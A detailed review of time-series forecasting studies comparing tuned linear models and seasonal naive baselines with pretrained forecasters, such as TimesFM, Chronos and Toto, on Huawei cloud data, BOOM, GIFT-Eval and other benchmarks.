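If tuning matters this much, a carefully tuned linear model should beat the fixed versions that most papers use as baselines. Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026), in *How Good Can Linear Models Be for Time-Series Forecasting?*, tested this with ridge regression, which suits a large search because each fit is a single calculation. Even without such a search, *From HL to H+L-1 Parameters* (2026) found that ridge regression had a 0.61% lower error than a linear model trained iteratively, averaged over 28 combinations of dataset and horizon.

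Huang and colleagues tuned linear models on eight standard benchmarks, searching over context length, normalisation, penalty strength and data augmentation, which adds modified copies of the training examples. The tuned models beat earlier linear forecasters in most combinations of dataset and horizon, and beat transformers, MLPs and convolutional networks on six of the eight benchmarks.

Their first finding is that the best context length differs a lot between series and often doesn't grow steadily with the horizon. They summarised the relationship as a power law, with the best length proportional to Hᵃ, where H is the horizon. The exponent a was 0.46 on ETTm2, so going from a horizon of 96 to 720 makes the best context about 2.5 times as long. On Exchange-Rate and Traffic, a was −0.19, so the same change makes it about a third shorter. The common assumption that longer forecasts need more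 history is therefore wrong for some datasets.

The second finding, from Huang and colleagues, is that when a search set how much of the most recent context to use for normalisation, it almost always selected part of the context rather than all of it. RLinear measures the level of a series over the whole context, while NLinear uses only the last value. Using part of the context is a compromise, because the average over the whole context can be out of date and the last value is noisy.

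They also found that series within one dataset often need different settings. Sharing settings across all series worked best on some datasets, giving each series its own worked best on others, and some datasets were in between. Using a single context length and penalty for all 321 electricity clients can therefore make linear models look worse than they are.

One published list of the tuned models' errors omits the horizon, but the figures look like 96-step results. If so, the tuned models have a lower error than the larger PatchTST on Weather (0.141 versus 0.149) but a higher one on Traffic (0.379 versus 0.360). On Exchange-Rate, their error is 0.081, the same as for repeating the last value.

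These results show that a linear model can match or beat the published accuracy of many networks. But the networks did not go through an equally thorough search, so the results don't show that networks are no better in general. Tuning also made linear regression competitive on the GIFT-Eval benchmark, where *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* reports that it beat iTransformer.

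### Preprocessing or architecture?

In *Beyond Holistic Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the parts of neural forecasting models by splitting existing ones into 49 components, such as normalisation methods, attention types and loss functions. From more than a million possible combinations, they selected about 136 models for each horizon so that nearly every workable pair of components appeared together at least once. They tested these models on 13 datasets.

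They then used analysis of variance to divide up the differences in error among these models:

| Stage | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing | 66.6% |
| Encoding of the series | 18.3% |
| Network architecture | 8.0% |
| Training choices, including context length | 7.1% |

Normalisation alone accounts for 63.0%. This share is large because the pool includes many models with no normalisation, and these often did badly. It is therefore weaker support than it first appears for Huang and colleagues' view that preprocessing matters more than the model.

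Suppose networks A and B have errors of 1.00 and 0.96 without normalisation, and 0.42 and 0.38 with it. Normalisation then explains 99.5% of the variance in the four errors. But every sensible developer will normalise, and the choice of architecture then still changes the error by about 10%. In the actual study, the two best normalisation methods had almost the same effect, so the 63.0% mainly reflects how harmful it is to leave normalisation out.

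The share of variance explained by architecture also depends on which models are compared. Among transformers alone, it was 15.4%. Context length explained only 1.6% of the variance overall, which could still be consistent with the evidence that it matters so much for linear models. If some datasets need a long context and others a short one, the effects can largely cancel in an average.

In Liang and colleagues' tests, patching also gave slightly worse forecasts on average than encoding single time steps, and among transformers it made no reliable difference. PatchTST's gains may therefore have come from a combination of choices, including normalisation and separate treatment of each channel. By contrast, *Unlocking the Power of Patch* attributes much of the success of newer transformers to their patches, not to attention.

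Liang and colleagues also trained a model to predict which components would work on a new dataset. They restricted it to MLPs because adding recurrent networks and transformers had brought almost no benefit. Combining the five options it ranked highest gave the lowest error in 10 of 14 comparisons with recent networks. This suggests that attention is often unnecessary, but not that a linear model would be enough, since MLPs are nonlinear. Combining five models usually improves accuracy by itself, and most of the networks in the comparison were single models.

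### Are the datasets too easy?

Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeking SOTA* that strong, stable cycles dominate the standard benchmark datasets, so simple methods capture most of what is predictable and complex networks have little left to learn. They want researchers to replace or supplement these datasets with ones that have sudden changes, drifting patterns and varying volatility, and to include simple baselines in every comparison.

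Their main numerical evidence is a plain autoregression, a linear method from the 1950s. Some of their results, compared with published errors for other models, are:

| Model | ETTh1, 96 | ETTh1, 720 | ETTh2, 96 | ETTh2, 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.358 | 0.424 | 0.271 | 0.395 |
| TimeMixer++ | 0.361 | 0.467 | 0.276 | 0.392 |
| iTransformer | 0.386 | 0.503 | 0.297 | 0.427 |
| PatchTST | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.308 | 0.436 |
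| DLinear | 0.375 | 0.472 | 0.289 | 0.605 |

Autoregression has the lowest error in three of the four columns and nearly the lowest in the other. At 720 steps it beat DLinear, which forecasts all the steps at once, even though an autoregression normally feeds its own forecasts back in. This casts doubt on Zeng and colleagues' idea that older methods lost because their errors built up.

The table exaggerates the gap for some networks, however. PatchTST's average error over the four horizons on ETTh1 is 0.507 in the table, but Brigato and colleagues' tuned version averaged 0.414. Autoregression is still better at 0.396, but only by about 5%. Results for the same model also vary widely between papers. For DLinear on ETTh2 at 720 steps, Saqur and colleagues list errors of 0.605 from the original paper, 0.839 from another group and 0.743 from their own run. All the autoregression results are for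 the ETT datasets, which come from only two electrical transformers.

The other datasets support the argument only in part. Electricity and Traffic have strong cycles. On Electricity, a flat line at the average has an error of about 1, and a linear model reduces this to 0.140, which leaves little room for improvement. Very small linear models also do well on the standard data. *From HL to H+L-1 Parameters* presents one with H + L − 1 coefficients. For a context of 336 steps and a horizon of 96, that is 431 coefficients, compared with 32,256 weights in a full linear model. The smaller model's average error was within 0.01% of FITS's.

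Simple forecasts win even on Exchange-Rate, which has no clear cycle. On all these datasets, a linear rule that copies the last value or the last week captures most of what anyone has managed to predict, so they are a poor test of whether a network can learn anything more complicated.

The early transformers' poor results on easy datasets are still failures, even if those datasets are unsuitable for showing what the models do well. FEDformer could have matched the last-value forecast on Exchange-Rate by learning to copy one number, but its error was 83% higher. A version that Zeng and colleagues measured had 20.7 million parameters, compared with about 140,000 for DLinear.

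The evidence against newer networks is much weaker. PatchTST beat the linear models on Traffic, even though that dataset has strong cycles. On MotorImagery, DLinear's error was 2.7 times iTransformer's, and tuning both models didn't close the gap.

*SpikeProphecy* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting the electrical activity of groups of brain cells, reports an even larger difference. Its main score measures the correlation between forecast and actual activity. Deep networks scored between 0.43 and 0.50. A linear model with a fixed, very weak ridge penalty matched its training data perfectly but scored −0.015 on new data. Choosing the penalty separately for each recording session raised the score only to 0.023.

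Part of that failure may be due to the linear model's size rather than its linearity. It used the past activity of the whole group to predict each brain cell, which meant about 7,000 inputs per cell. A model that used only a cell's own past would have far fewer weights to estimate and would be a better test of how much the networks gain from being nonlinear.

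## Why did copying the previous day beat six pretrained models on cloud data?

Copying the previous day probably won because demand in this test repeated closely from one day to the next, and the pretrained models had less than two days of context to detect that pattern. The seasonal naive forecast didn't have to detect it, because the testers gave it the cycle length. Toner and colleagues published the study in February 2025. Pretrained models have mostly won in later tests on similar data, but those tests used different series and often a different baseline.

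### The Huawei test

The series count requests to run functions, which are small programs that customers upload to a serverless cloud provider. The provider runs a function whenever a request for it arrives. If the provider can forecast requests, it can have enough machines ready before a surge without paying for idle ones the rest of the time. Many of these series exist only briefly, so a forecaster that needs no training is attractive.

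Toner and colleagues used publicly released data from Huawei data centres in five regions of China. They left out one region because it was much smaller and sparser than the others, and made one dataset from each of the remaining four. The datasets, D1 to D4, have 17, 18, 7 and 8 channels. They added up the requests in each five-minute interval, so the daily cycle is 288 steps long. The context of 520 steps covers 43 hours, and the horizons of 30, 96 and 336 steps cover 2.5, 8 and 28 hours. Each forecaster made a new forecast at every step.

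All six pretrained models ran zero-shot, and the testers report that none had trained on this data or any other cloud demand data. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai are transformers that learned from billions of data points. The testers used the "tiny" and "small" versions of Chronos and Moirai. TTM is a much smaller network of a different design. Mamba4Cast learned only from artificial series. VisionTS uses an image model trained to fill in hidden parts of photographs, with no training on time series.

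The first baseline copied the last 288 steps. The second was the per-channel ridge regression described earlier, which the testers refitted as new data came in.

### Twelve wins out of twelve

The table gives the MASE (the error divided by the seasonal naive forecast's error within the context) at the shortest and longest horizons:

| Dataset, horizon | Seasonal naive | Linear | VisionTS | TTM | Moirai | Chronos | TimesFM | Mamba4Cast |
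|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, 30 | 1.58 | 1.40 | 1.76 | 1.60 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| D1, 336 | 2.81 | 3.18 | 2.87 | 3.40 | 3.59 | 8.07 | 7.23 | 7.57 |
| D2, 30 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.69 | 1.84 | 2.44 | 2.45 | 2.77 | 3.21 |
| D2, 336 | 1.82 | 2.26 | 2.11 | 3.00 | 3.98 | 5.73 | 6.35 | 13.27 |
| D3, 30 | 1.18 | 1.08 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 2.04 | 2.18 | 2.50 |
| D3, 336 | 1.24 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 2.13 | 2.57 | 3.26 | 3.91 | 5.70 |
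| D4, 30 | 1.35 | 1.58 | 1.62 | 2.62 | 2.84 | 2.95 | 2.73 | 3.55 |
| D4, 336 | 1.31 | 1.70 | 1.41 | 2.37 | 2.60 | 2.80 | 2.66 | 5.23 |

The seasonal naive forecast beat all six pretrained models in every one of the 12 combinations of dataset and horizon. Most of the margins were large, but TTM came within about 1% of it on D1 at 30 steps, and VisionTS within about 2% on D1 at 336. Averaged over the 12 combinations with a geometric mean, VisionTS's MASE was 1.16 times the seasonal naive forecast's. The ratio was 1.53 for TTM, 1.87 for Moirai, 2.36 for Chronos, 2.51 for TimesFM and 3.25 for Mamba4Cast.

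The ridge model did less well than the paper's summary suggests. Toner and colleagues state that no pretrained model performed as well as either baseline. The ridge model was the best of eight methods in four combinations (D1, D2 and D3 at 30 steps, and D3 at 96), but VisionTS beat it in five others. The ratio of the ridge model's error to the seasonal naive forecast's averaged 0.98 at 30 steps, 1.09 at 96 and 1.17 at 336, so on average it improved on copying only at the shortest horizon.

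The linear model scored poorly partly because MASE puts methods fitted to squared errors at a disadvantage on spiky series. On D4, its MASE was 17% to 30% higher than the seasonal naive forecast's, but its RMSSE, which uses squared errors, was only 2% to 5% higher.

On D1, the seasonal naive forecast's MASE rises from 1.58 at 30 steps to 2.81 at 336, although copying yesterday's value should be about as accurate 20 hours ahead as it is one hour ahead. A likely reason is that demand alternates between calm and turbulent stretches. A calm context gives a small denominator, so a forecast made just before turbulence gets a very large score and raises the average a lot. The calm usually lasts through a short horizon but often ends during a long one.

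The 12 results are also not fully independent. The three horizons use the same series, and all four datasets come from one company and cover only 30 days each.

### Missed spikes and a near-copy

The example forecasts show what went wrong. On the third channel of D2, demand followed a clear daily pattern with a large spike. TimesFM, Chronos and Mamba4Cast missed the pattern. TTM got the rough shape but left out the spike, as did Moirai. Both baselines forecast the spike, which matters most to a cloud provider because having too few machines at that moment slows service. Toner and colleagues present a second set of forecasts with the same faults as evidence that such failures are common. The averages in the table are better evidence, because the second set is from the same channel and starts only two and a half hours before the first.

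Moirai's forecasts sometimes changed drastically even though its context had barely changed. In one case on D2, it gave a reasonable forecast, then a chaotic one five minutes later, and then a reasonable one again five minutes after that.

VisionTS did best of the six because its forecasts were close to a seasonal copy. On D1, the median correlation between its forecasts and the seasonal naive ones was 0.9992. But correlation ignores scale, so halving every rise and fall in a forecast would not change it, and in the published example VisionTS did forecast the right shape with damped peaks. Damping should help when peaks occur by chance, since yesterday's peak is then a poor guide to today's values, but it hurt VisionTS because these peaks recurred.

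The baselines were also faster. Of the pretrained models, the testers timed only TTM, the most efficient, on two ordinary processors. On D1 it took 52 seconds at a horizon of 30 steps, compared with 30 for the linear model and 20 for the seasonal naive forecast. At 336 steps it took 202 seconds, about five times as long as the linear model, because the released version of TTM forecasts at most 96 steps and must use its own output as input to go further. Copying involves almost no arithmetic, so running the test itself probably took up most of the seasonal naive forecast's 20 seconds.

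### Less than two days of context

The pretrained models' context of 520 steps holds only 1.8 daily cycles. For each of the first 56 steps of a forecast, it contains just one earlier value from the same time of day, so this holds for the whole 30-step horizon. If yesterday's demand jumped at 3 p.m., the context doesn't show whether it jumps at 3 p.m. every day or did so once. The seasonal naive forecast assumes a repeat, and on this data the assumption was right. The linear model had the same short context, but its weights were fitted to weeks of earlier data in which the spikes recurred.

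A second study supports this explanation. Lee and colleagues, a team of the same five researchers, ran five of the six models on nine standard datasets in the same versions, with the same context length and the same horizons. Most of these datasets are hourly, so 520 steps cover about three weeks. Their main results don't include the seasonal naive forecast, but VisionTS can serve as a common yardstick. The table divides each model's MASE at 96 steps by that of VisionTS:

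| Dataset | Daily cycles in the context | TTM | Moirai | Chronos | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 21.7 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| ETTm1 | 5.4 | 0.93 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.97 |
| Weather | 3.6 | 0.84 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 0.88 |
| Huawei D1 | 1.8 | 1.16 | 1.35 | 2.86 | 2.93 |
| Huawei D4 | 1.8 | 1.66 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 1.87 |

The ratios lie between 0.79 and 1.21 on all nine standard datasets and between 1.16 and 2.96 on the four Huawei datasets. So the same small models, with the same number of input values, were competitive when those values covered at least three and a half days. Model size alone therefore probably didn't cause the failure. This doesn't prove that the short context caused it, because the Huawei series are also spikier, and TTM and TimesFM don't appear to get worse as the context shrinks from 21.7 cycles to 3.6.

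A longer context could therefore change the result, because a pretrained model could compare several days while the seasonal naive forecast would still copy only one. The model would have to recognise the cycle, though, as averaging out noise would not be enough. In the earlier example of a fixed cycle with normal noise, averaging seven days instead of copying one cut the error by 24%, whereas TimesFM's error would have to fall by about 60% to match that of the seasonal naive forecast.

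### Which other choices could matter?

The choice of channels could also change the result. Toner and colleagues picked very active functions and left out highly random ones, which they considered unsuitable for forecasting. D1 has 17 channels from a region with 2,487 functions. They chose the channels before studying any model, so they didn't pick series because pretrained models failed on them. But removing random channels favours a method that copies the previous day.

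On a series of pure normal noise, the best flat forecast has an error 0.71 times that of the seasonal copy. If a pretrained model achieved this on every random channel and kept its existing ratio on the regular ones, a rough calculation gives the share of random channels at which it would match the seasonal naive forecast in a geometric mean. The share is about 30% for VisionTS, 56% for TTM and 73% for TimesFM. Such shares are possible in real cloud data. *CloudCons*, which uses processor loads from Huawei, describes clear daily patterns in the heavy workloads but irregular fluctuations in most of the light ones. A broader sample might therefore have made some of the pretrained models look better than copying. Their forecasts on the regular channels would still have been poor, even though copying the previous day worked well there.

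Larger versions of Chronos and Moirai might have done better, but *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) found that in several competing model families, larger versions sometimes ranked below smaller ones. The models' age may matter more than their size, since all six date from 2024 or earlier.

The linear model's comparison with the pretrained models is uneven, because it learned from the whole history of each channel while they had only the context. This can't change the main result, because the seasonal naive forecast had the same 520 values as the pretrained models and used only the last 288. Its only advantage was that it was given the cycle length of 288 steps. That advantage is real in the test but small in practice, because anyone running a data centre knows that demand has a daily cycle.

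The published tables contain a few slips, none of which changes the conclusion. In the RMSSE table, the row for D1 at 30 steps repeats the MASE figures for every method except the linear model, which looks like a copying error. In the other 11 rows, the seasonal naive forecast still beats every pretrained model, and VisionTS beats the linear model only once, so the claim about "either" baseline is closer to true by RMSSE. The list of channels for D2 also repeats two numbers. If these are real duplicates and not misprints, D2 has 16 different channels instead of 18, and two of them count double.

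The study motivates zero-shot forecasting partly by the fact that providers often have to forecast functions that are only a few hours or days old, but it does not test this case, because every series runs for 30 days. Pretrained models have their best chance of beating the copying method when histories are short, and on a function's first day there is no previous day to copy.

### Combining a pretrained model with a linear one

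The same researchers didn't conclude that pretrained forecasters are useless. In the study with nine standard datasets, Lee and colleagues tested the method mentioned earlier, which averages a pretrained model's forecasts with those of a linear model that learns as new data arrive. They called it AdapTS, then renamed it ELF when they published it at the machine-learning conference ICML later in 2025.

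If P is the sum of the pretrained model's MASE values over past updates, and Q is the same sum for the linear model, the pretrained model's weight in the average is

w = e^(−ηP) / (e^(−ηP) + e^(−ηQ))

with η set to 0.5. An update takes place every 200 steps. The method computes one weight from the whole history and another from roughly the last five updates, so that it can react when conditions change. A third weighting of the same kind then blends these two, according to which has given better forecasts.

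The Huawei results show how this method would behave with a poor pretrained model. On D2 at 96 steps, TimesFM had a MASE of 5.06 and the linear model 1.55. If that gap held in every update, the weight on TimesFM would be 15% after one update and about 0.02% after five, so the combination would be almost entirely the linear forecast. On D4 at the same horizon, VisionTS had a MASE of 1.42 and the linear model 1.58, so its weight would be about 60% after five updates and 96% after 40. The method therefore limits the damage from a bad pretrained model even if the user doesn't know in advance which model is bad.

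Lee and colleagues didn't report results on the Huawei data. On the nine standard datasets, combining the linear model with a pretrained model gave a lower MASE than the pretrained model alone in all 129 comparisons. The gains ranged from 0.1% to 52%, and for VisionTS they averaged more than 10%. With Chronos on ETTh1, the weight on the pretrained model fell over time for most channels as the linear model gathered data, but on some channels Chronos stayed ahead throughout. The main results don't list the linear model by itself, so they don't show how much the pretrained model adds to it.

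The other way to use new data is to keep fine-tuning the pretrained model. Updating TTM this way took about 15 minutes on two processors, compared with 0.38 seconds for AdapTS, and the resulting forecasts were less accurate. Lee and colleagues consider this much computation impractical in many settings. It might be acceptable for a single dataset of five-minute readings, since 200 steps last nearly 17 hours, but a provider with thousands of series would struggle.

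### Monitoring data from Datadog

Pretrained models clearly won in a much larger test. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, built the BOOM benchmark from its own internal monitoring data. It contains about 350 million readings in 2,807 groups of series, including processor load, memory use, error rates and response times. *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025) introduces BOOM together with Toto, Datadog's own pretrained forecaster, and reports scores relative to the seasonal naive forecast. The second measure, CRPS, scores the whole range of outcomes that a model forecasts.

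| Model | Relative MASE | Relative CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Toto | 0.617 | 0.375 |
| Moirai (base) | 0.710 | 0.428 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 0.725 | 0.447 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 0.726 | 0.451 |
| Timer | 0.796 | 0.639 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 0.824 | 0.736 |
| Auto-ETS | 0.842 | 1.975 |
| Time-MoE (large) | 0.881 | 0.643 |
| VisionTS | 0.988 | 0.673 |
| Auto-Theta | 1.123 | 1.018 |

Toto had an advantage because about 43% of its training data were Datadog's own metrics. Cohen and colleagues took these metrics from the company's production systems and the test data from a separate staging environment, where engineers try out software before release. This keeps the test readings out of the training set, but both sets come from the same company's software and monitoring habits. The advantage doesn't explain the overall result, because Moirai, TimesFM and Chronos come from other developers and their errors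 were still 27% to 29% below the seasonal naive forecast's.

VisionTS helps to reconcile BOOM with the Huawei test. It was the best pretrained model on the Huawei data and the worst on BOOM, yet its error was fairly close to the seasonal naive forecast's in both, with average ratios of 1.16 and 0.99. If VisionTS mostly copies the last cycle on both kinds of data, its change in rank reflects how well copying works compared with the other methods. Consistent with this, Cohen and colleagues found that BOOM's series are less periodic and more irregular than those of general benchmarks. The Huawei channels had strong daily cycles, and the testers had removed the random ones. However, BOOM also used larger or newer versions of Moirai, Chronos and TimesFM, so the data may not be the whole explanation.

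BOOM is also a weaker test of copying the previous day. Its series have at most 16,384 steps, so a series with readings every 10 seconds covers less than two days. In some series, long constant stretches bring the seasonal naive forecast's error close to zero, so Cohen and colleagues evaluated the worst of these separately. This is reasonable, but it removes from the main score some of the series where copying is hardest to beat.

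The comparison doesn't include ridge regression either. The nearest equivalent is Auto-ARIMA, which fits a linear model to each series and chooses its structure automatically. Toto's relative MASE is 25% lower than Auto-ARIMA's and Moirai's is 14% lower, while Time-MoE and VisionTS do worse than Auto-ARIMA. A tuned ridge model might score anywhere in this range.

In June 2026, Datadog released Toto 2.0 in five sizes, from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Khwaja and colleagues report each model's average rank on BOOM by CRPS, with lower ranks being better:

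| Model | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Toto 2.0, 2.5 billion | 3.88 |
| Toto 2.0, 1 billion | 3.96 |
| Toto 2.0, 313 million | 4.26 |
| Toto 2.0, 22 million | 5.53 |
| Toto 1.0, 151 million | 6.94 |
| Toto 2.0, 4 million | 7.17 |
| Chronos-2 | 7.39 |

The ranks show steady progress, but they don't measure how far the models are from the baseline. Toto 1.0 already had a relative MASE of 0.617, and every version of Toto 2.0 except the smallest ranks above it, so these models are almost certainly well ahead of the seasonal naive forecast on BOOM. Toto 2.0 still has a home advantage, because 42.5% of its training data are Datadog metrics and the rest are artificial series.

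Even the largest version can lose a pattern that copying would keep. Khwaja and colleagues tested the models on an artificial signal made of three waves that repeat every 500, 100 and 20 steps. At a horizon of 8,192 steps, the 4-million version gave flat or noisy forecasts, Chronos-2 had lost the pattern well before the end, and the 2.5-billion version still lost some of the structure. They acknowledge that a properly fitted seasonal model would continue the signal cleanly. Because 500 is a multiple of both 100 and 20, the signal repeats every 500 steps, so without noise a seasonal naive forecast with m = 500 would be exact at any horizon, with no fitting. The failure is milder than the one on the Huawei data, and it occurs in much newer models at a far longer horizon.

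### Cisco's results against the last value

A third company has tested pretrained models on monitoring data at the same five-minute interval as the Huawei study. Gou, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Time Series Model Technical Report*, describe a forecaster that they built by training TimesFM 2.0 further, with more than half of the new data coming from monitoring. It receives two contexts, one of 512 recent values and one of 512 averages that each cover 60 steps. For five-minute readings, the second context reaches back 107 days. The other models in this table received only the 512 recent values. The figures are mean absolute errors over the next 128 steps, divided by the error of the last-value forecast:

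| Model | 1-minute data | 5-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 0.479 | 0.551 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.602 | 0.598 |
| Toto 1.0 | 0.606 | 0.616 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.627 | 0.622 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.758 | 0.699 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 0.855 | 0.877 |

For the five-minute data, the recent context covers 43 hours, almost exactly the same as in the Huawei test. Chronos-2, Toto and TimesFM 2.5 still had errors about 40% below the baseline's, so newer models can make good use of a context this short. However, this baseline repeated the last value instead of copying the previous day. Gou and colleagues chose it because "no natural seasonality is available" for this data, but their own examples include series with strong periodic patterns, and they justify the longer context by the need to capture weekly cycles. The five-minute context was long enough to copy the previous day, though the one-minute context, which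 covers less than nine hours, was not.

The missing comparison matters because repeating the last value ignores any daily cycle, and the forecasts cover 128 five-minute steps, or almost 11 hours. A seasonal naive forecast might have achieved much of the same 40% on the regular series, but would probably have done badly on the irregular ones.

Gou and colleagues also filtered the test data with rules like those they used for the training data. They removed windows with long flat stretches, where repeating the last value is a nearly perfect forecast, and windows in which the series suddenly became far more variable, which no model could have predicted. Both rules tend to widen the gap between a good model and the last-value forecast. Like the channel selection in the Huawei study, they reflect a judgement about which series are worth forecasting, and in both studies that judgement favoured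 the method that performed best.

Cisco's own model did best, but it had two advantages over the others. It received a much longer history, and it had trained on the same kind of data, though from different series and an earlier period. It beat Chronos-2 by 8% on the five-minute data. In a second test, on different windows, the other models received 1,024 recent values and the lead was 4%.

### Has anyone repeated the Huawei test?

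No published study appears to have run the 2026 models on the four Huawei datasets. The closest is *CloudCons* (June 2026), which tests Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2, Toto and three other pretrained models on data from Huawei, Microsoft and Google. Its Huawei data are 174 series of processor load, not function requests, and the study removed short, constant and incomplete series but not random ones. It concludes that the pretrained models forecast more accurately than the statistical methods and the neural networks trained on the data, but that better forecasts didn't automatically lead to better decisions about how to pack workloads onto machines.

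The statistical methods in that comparison are Auto-ARIMA, Auto-ETS and Auto-Theta, so it doesn't show whether the new models would beat copying the previous day. Its researchers say the Huawei and BOOM findings conflict because each came from a single company's data. One of the lead researchers, Chenghao Liu, has since joined Datadog and worked on Toto 2.0.

A rerun would be easy, since Toner and colleagues have released the four datasets. The main difficulty is that any model trained on public data since early 2025 may have been trained on these datasets. The base versions of Toto 2.0 avoid this problem because they were trained only on Datadog's metrics and artificial series. Running them once with 520 steps of context and once with 2,048, which is about seven days, would separate the effect of a newer model from that of a longer context.

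## How do pretrained models compare with these baselines on public benchmarks?

The best pretrained models now clearly beat the seasonal naive forecast on the main public benchmarks, with errors about 30% lower on GIFT-Eval. The size of their lead over a well-tuned linear model is less clear, because benchmark tables rarely include one. Overlap between pretraining and test data has probably helped the pretrained models somewhat, but it can't explain most of their lead over the seasonal naive forecast.

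### 97 tasks from 55 datasets

GIFT-Eval contains about 144,000 series from seven domains, recorded at intervals ranging from ten seconds to a year. Its 23 sources become 55 datasets when each frequency is counted separately. According to Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, these make 97 tasks because 34 datasets have one forecast horizon and 21 have three (short, medium and long). The medium and long horizons are 10 and 15 times the short one, so a short horizon of 48 steps gives a medium horizon of 480 and a long horizon of 720.

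The last 10% of each dataset is for testing, and models that need training can use the other 90%. Forecasts start at regular intervals, and the periods they cover do not overlap.

Every task has the same weight in the overall score, but some domains have many more tasks than others. The average ranks that Aksu and colleagues report imply 32 tasks from energy, 20 from web and cloud services, and four from sales. The 48,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition count as a single task. The overall score therefore depends more on performance on energy and cloud data than on sales data.

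### Scores against the seasonal naive forecast

Ansari and colleagues compare Chronos-2, their pretrained model at Amazon, with 17 other methods on GIFT-Eval. They also report results on fev-bench and on Chronos-Bench-II, a set of 27 tasks with mostly short histories. All the skill scores below, in percent, use the seasonal naive forecast as the reference:

| Model | GIFT-Eval, MASE | GIFT-Eval, WQL | fev-bench, MASE | Chronos-Bench-II, MASE |
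|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 30.2 | 51.4 | 35.5 | 26.5 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 29.5 | 51.0 | 30.3 | 23.3 |
| TiRex | 27.6 | 50.2 | 30.0 | 22.2 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 27.2 | 48.4 | 27.3 | 19.8 |
| Toto 1.0 | 25.2 | 48.6 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| PatchTST | 15.1 | 41.3 | 18.4 | 17.7 |
| TTM-R2 | −2.0 | 12.7 | 8.3 | −7.0 |
| Auto-ARIMA | −7.4 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 16.0 |
| TimePFN | −18.4 | 0.3 | −4.0 | −25.0 |
| DeepAR | −34.3 | 14.7 | 17.5 | 18.4 |

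PatchTST, Auto-ARIMA and DeepAR, another neural network, learned from each target dataset. The others are pretrained.

Chronos-2 scores 30.2% on GIFT-Eval (95% interval 26.5% to 34.5%) and 51.4% on weighted quantile loss (95% interval 47.0% to 55.3%).

The second score is higher mainly because WQL also measures how well a model predicts the range of outcomes. The 23% reduction in quantile loss from good intervals, calculated earlier, would raise a skill score of 30.2% to about 46%. The other five points must come from other causes, such as errors that aren't normally distributed or WQL's different weighting of the series.

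TTM-R2, Auto-ARIMA and DeepAR all beat the seasonal naive forecast on WQL but lose to it on MASE. DeepAR's central forecasts are much worse than a copy of the last cycle.

Pretrained models can still fail to beat the seasonal naive forecast. TimePFN has a worse MASE than this baseline on all three benchmarks. TTM-R2's interval on GIFT-Eval runs from −10.5% to 5.4%, which includes zero, so it is not reliably different from the baseline. TTM-R2 wins 35% of its pairwise comparisons with other methods, against 29% for the seasonal naive forecast, which suggests that it loses less often but by more.

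Part of Chronos-2's lead on fev-bench comes from information that the seasonal naive forecast ignores. Many of the benchmark's tasks include related series or known future events, such as promotions. When Ansari and colleagues made Chronos-2 forecast each series using only its own past, its skill score fell by 4.1 points, to about 31%. TimesFM 2.5, which also forecasts each series separately, has a similar score.

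### Newer models

*TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) announced Google's latest model, which can also forecast several series together, on 31 August 2026. DataNorth's *Google releases TimesFM-3* reports that Google ranks the model first among pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and a newer benchmark called TIME.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (October 2026) also puts TimesFM-3 slightly ahead on GIFT-Eval. Averaged over the paper's eight categories of series, TimesFM-3's relative error is about 3% lower than Chronos-2's at short horizons, less than 2% lower at medium ones and 5% lower at long ones. Chronos-2 has the lower error in some categories. If TimesFM-3's MASE were 3% lower than Chronos-2's over the whole benchmark, its skill score would be about 32%.

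*Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) reports that ci-proto XL took the lead on fev-bench in November, ahead of TimesFM-3, Toto 2.0 and Chronos-2. The model's developers also adjust its forecasts outside the network. For example, they turn each series upside down, forecast it again, flip the result back and average the two forecasts. Two constants in this procedure come from fev-bench's validation data, so the model is slightly tuned to the benchmark, unlike the seasonal naive forecast, which has no such constants.

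IBM Research claims first place on GIFT-Eval for two of its models, FlowState-r1.1 on MASE and PatchTST-FM-r1 for forecasting the range of outcomes. The claim covers only replicable models that have no data leakage and don't rely on AI agents. Several developers can claim to lead the same benchmark because there are so many conditions and the gaps between models are so small.

### Can the benchmark separate the best models?

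Wen and colleagues tested how much of the difference between the leading models could be due to chance. Their model, which IBM released as PatchTST-FM-r1, is a standard transformer trained on public and synthetic data. They compared a version of it that had no known exposure to the GIFT-Eval test data against Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and Timer-S1, another recent pretrained model.

They drew random samples from the 55 datasets, allowing repeats, and kept all the horizons of a dataset together. This avoids treating its three horizons as independent evidence. They did this 10,000 times and recalculated the ratio of the two models' errors each time:

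| Wen and colleagues' model compared with | MASE ratio | 95% interval | CRPS ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.013 | 0.987 to 1.041 | 0.995 | 0.965 to 1.022 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.003 | 0.977 to 1.032 | 0.985 | 0.958 to 1.012 |
| Timer-S1 | 1.020 | 0.982 to 1.062 | 0.995 | 0.963 to 1.031 |

A ratio of 1 means equal errors, and all six intervals include it. The benchmark therefore can't reliably separate this model from any of the other three. (CRPS here is the same measure as weighted quantile loss.)

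Wen and colleagues didn't test the other three models against each other. Ansari and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with TimesFM 2.5 using the Wilcoxon test and found no reliable difference on MASE (p = 0.097) or WQL (p = 0.22). They did find a reliable difference between Chronos-2 and TiRex, but their test treats all 97 tasks as independent.

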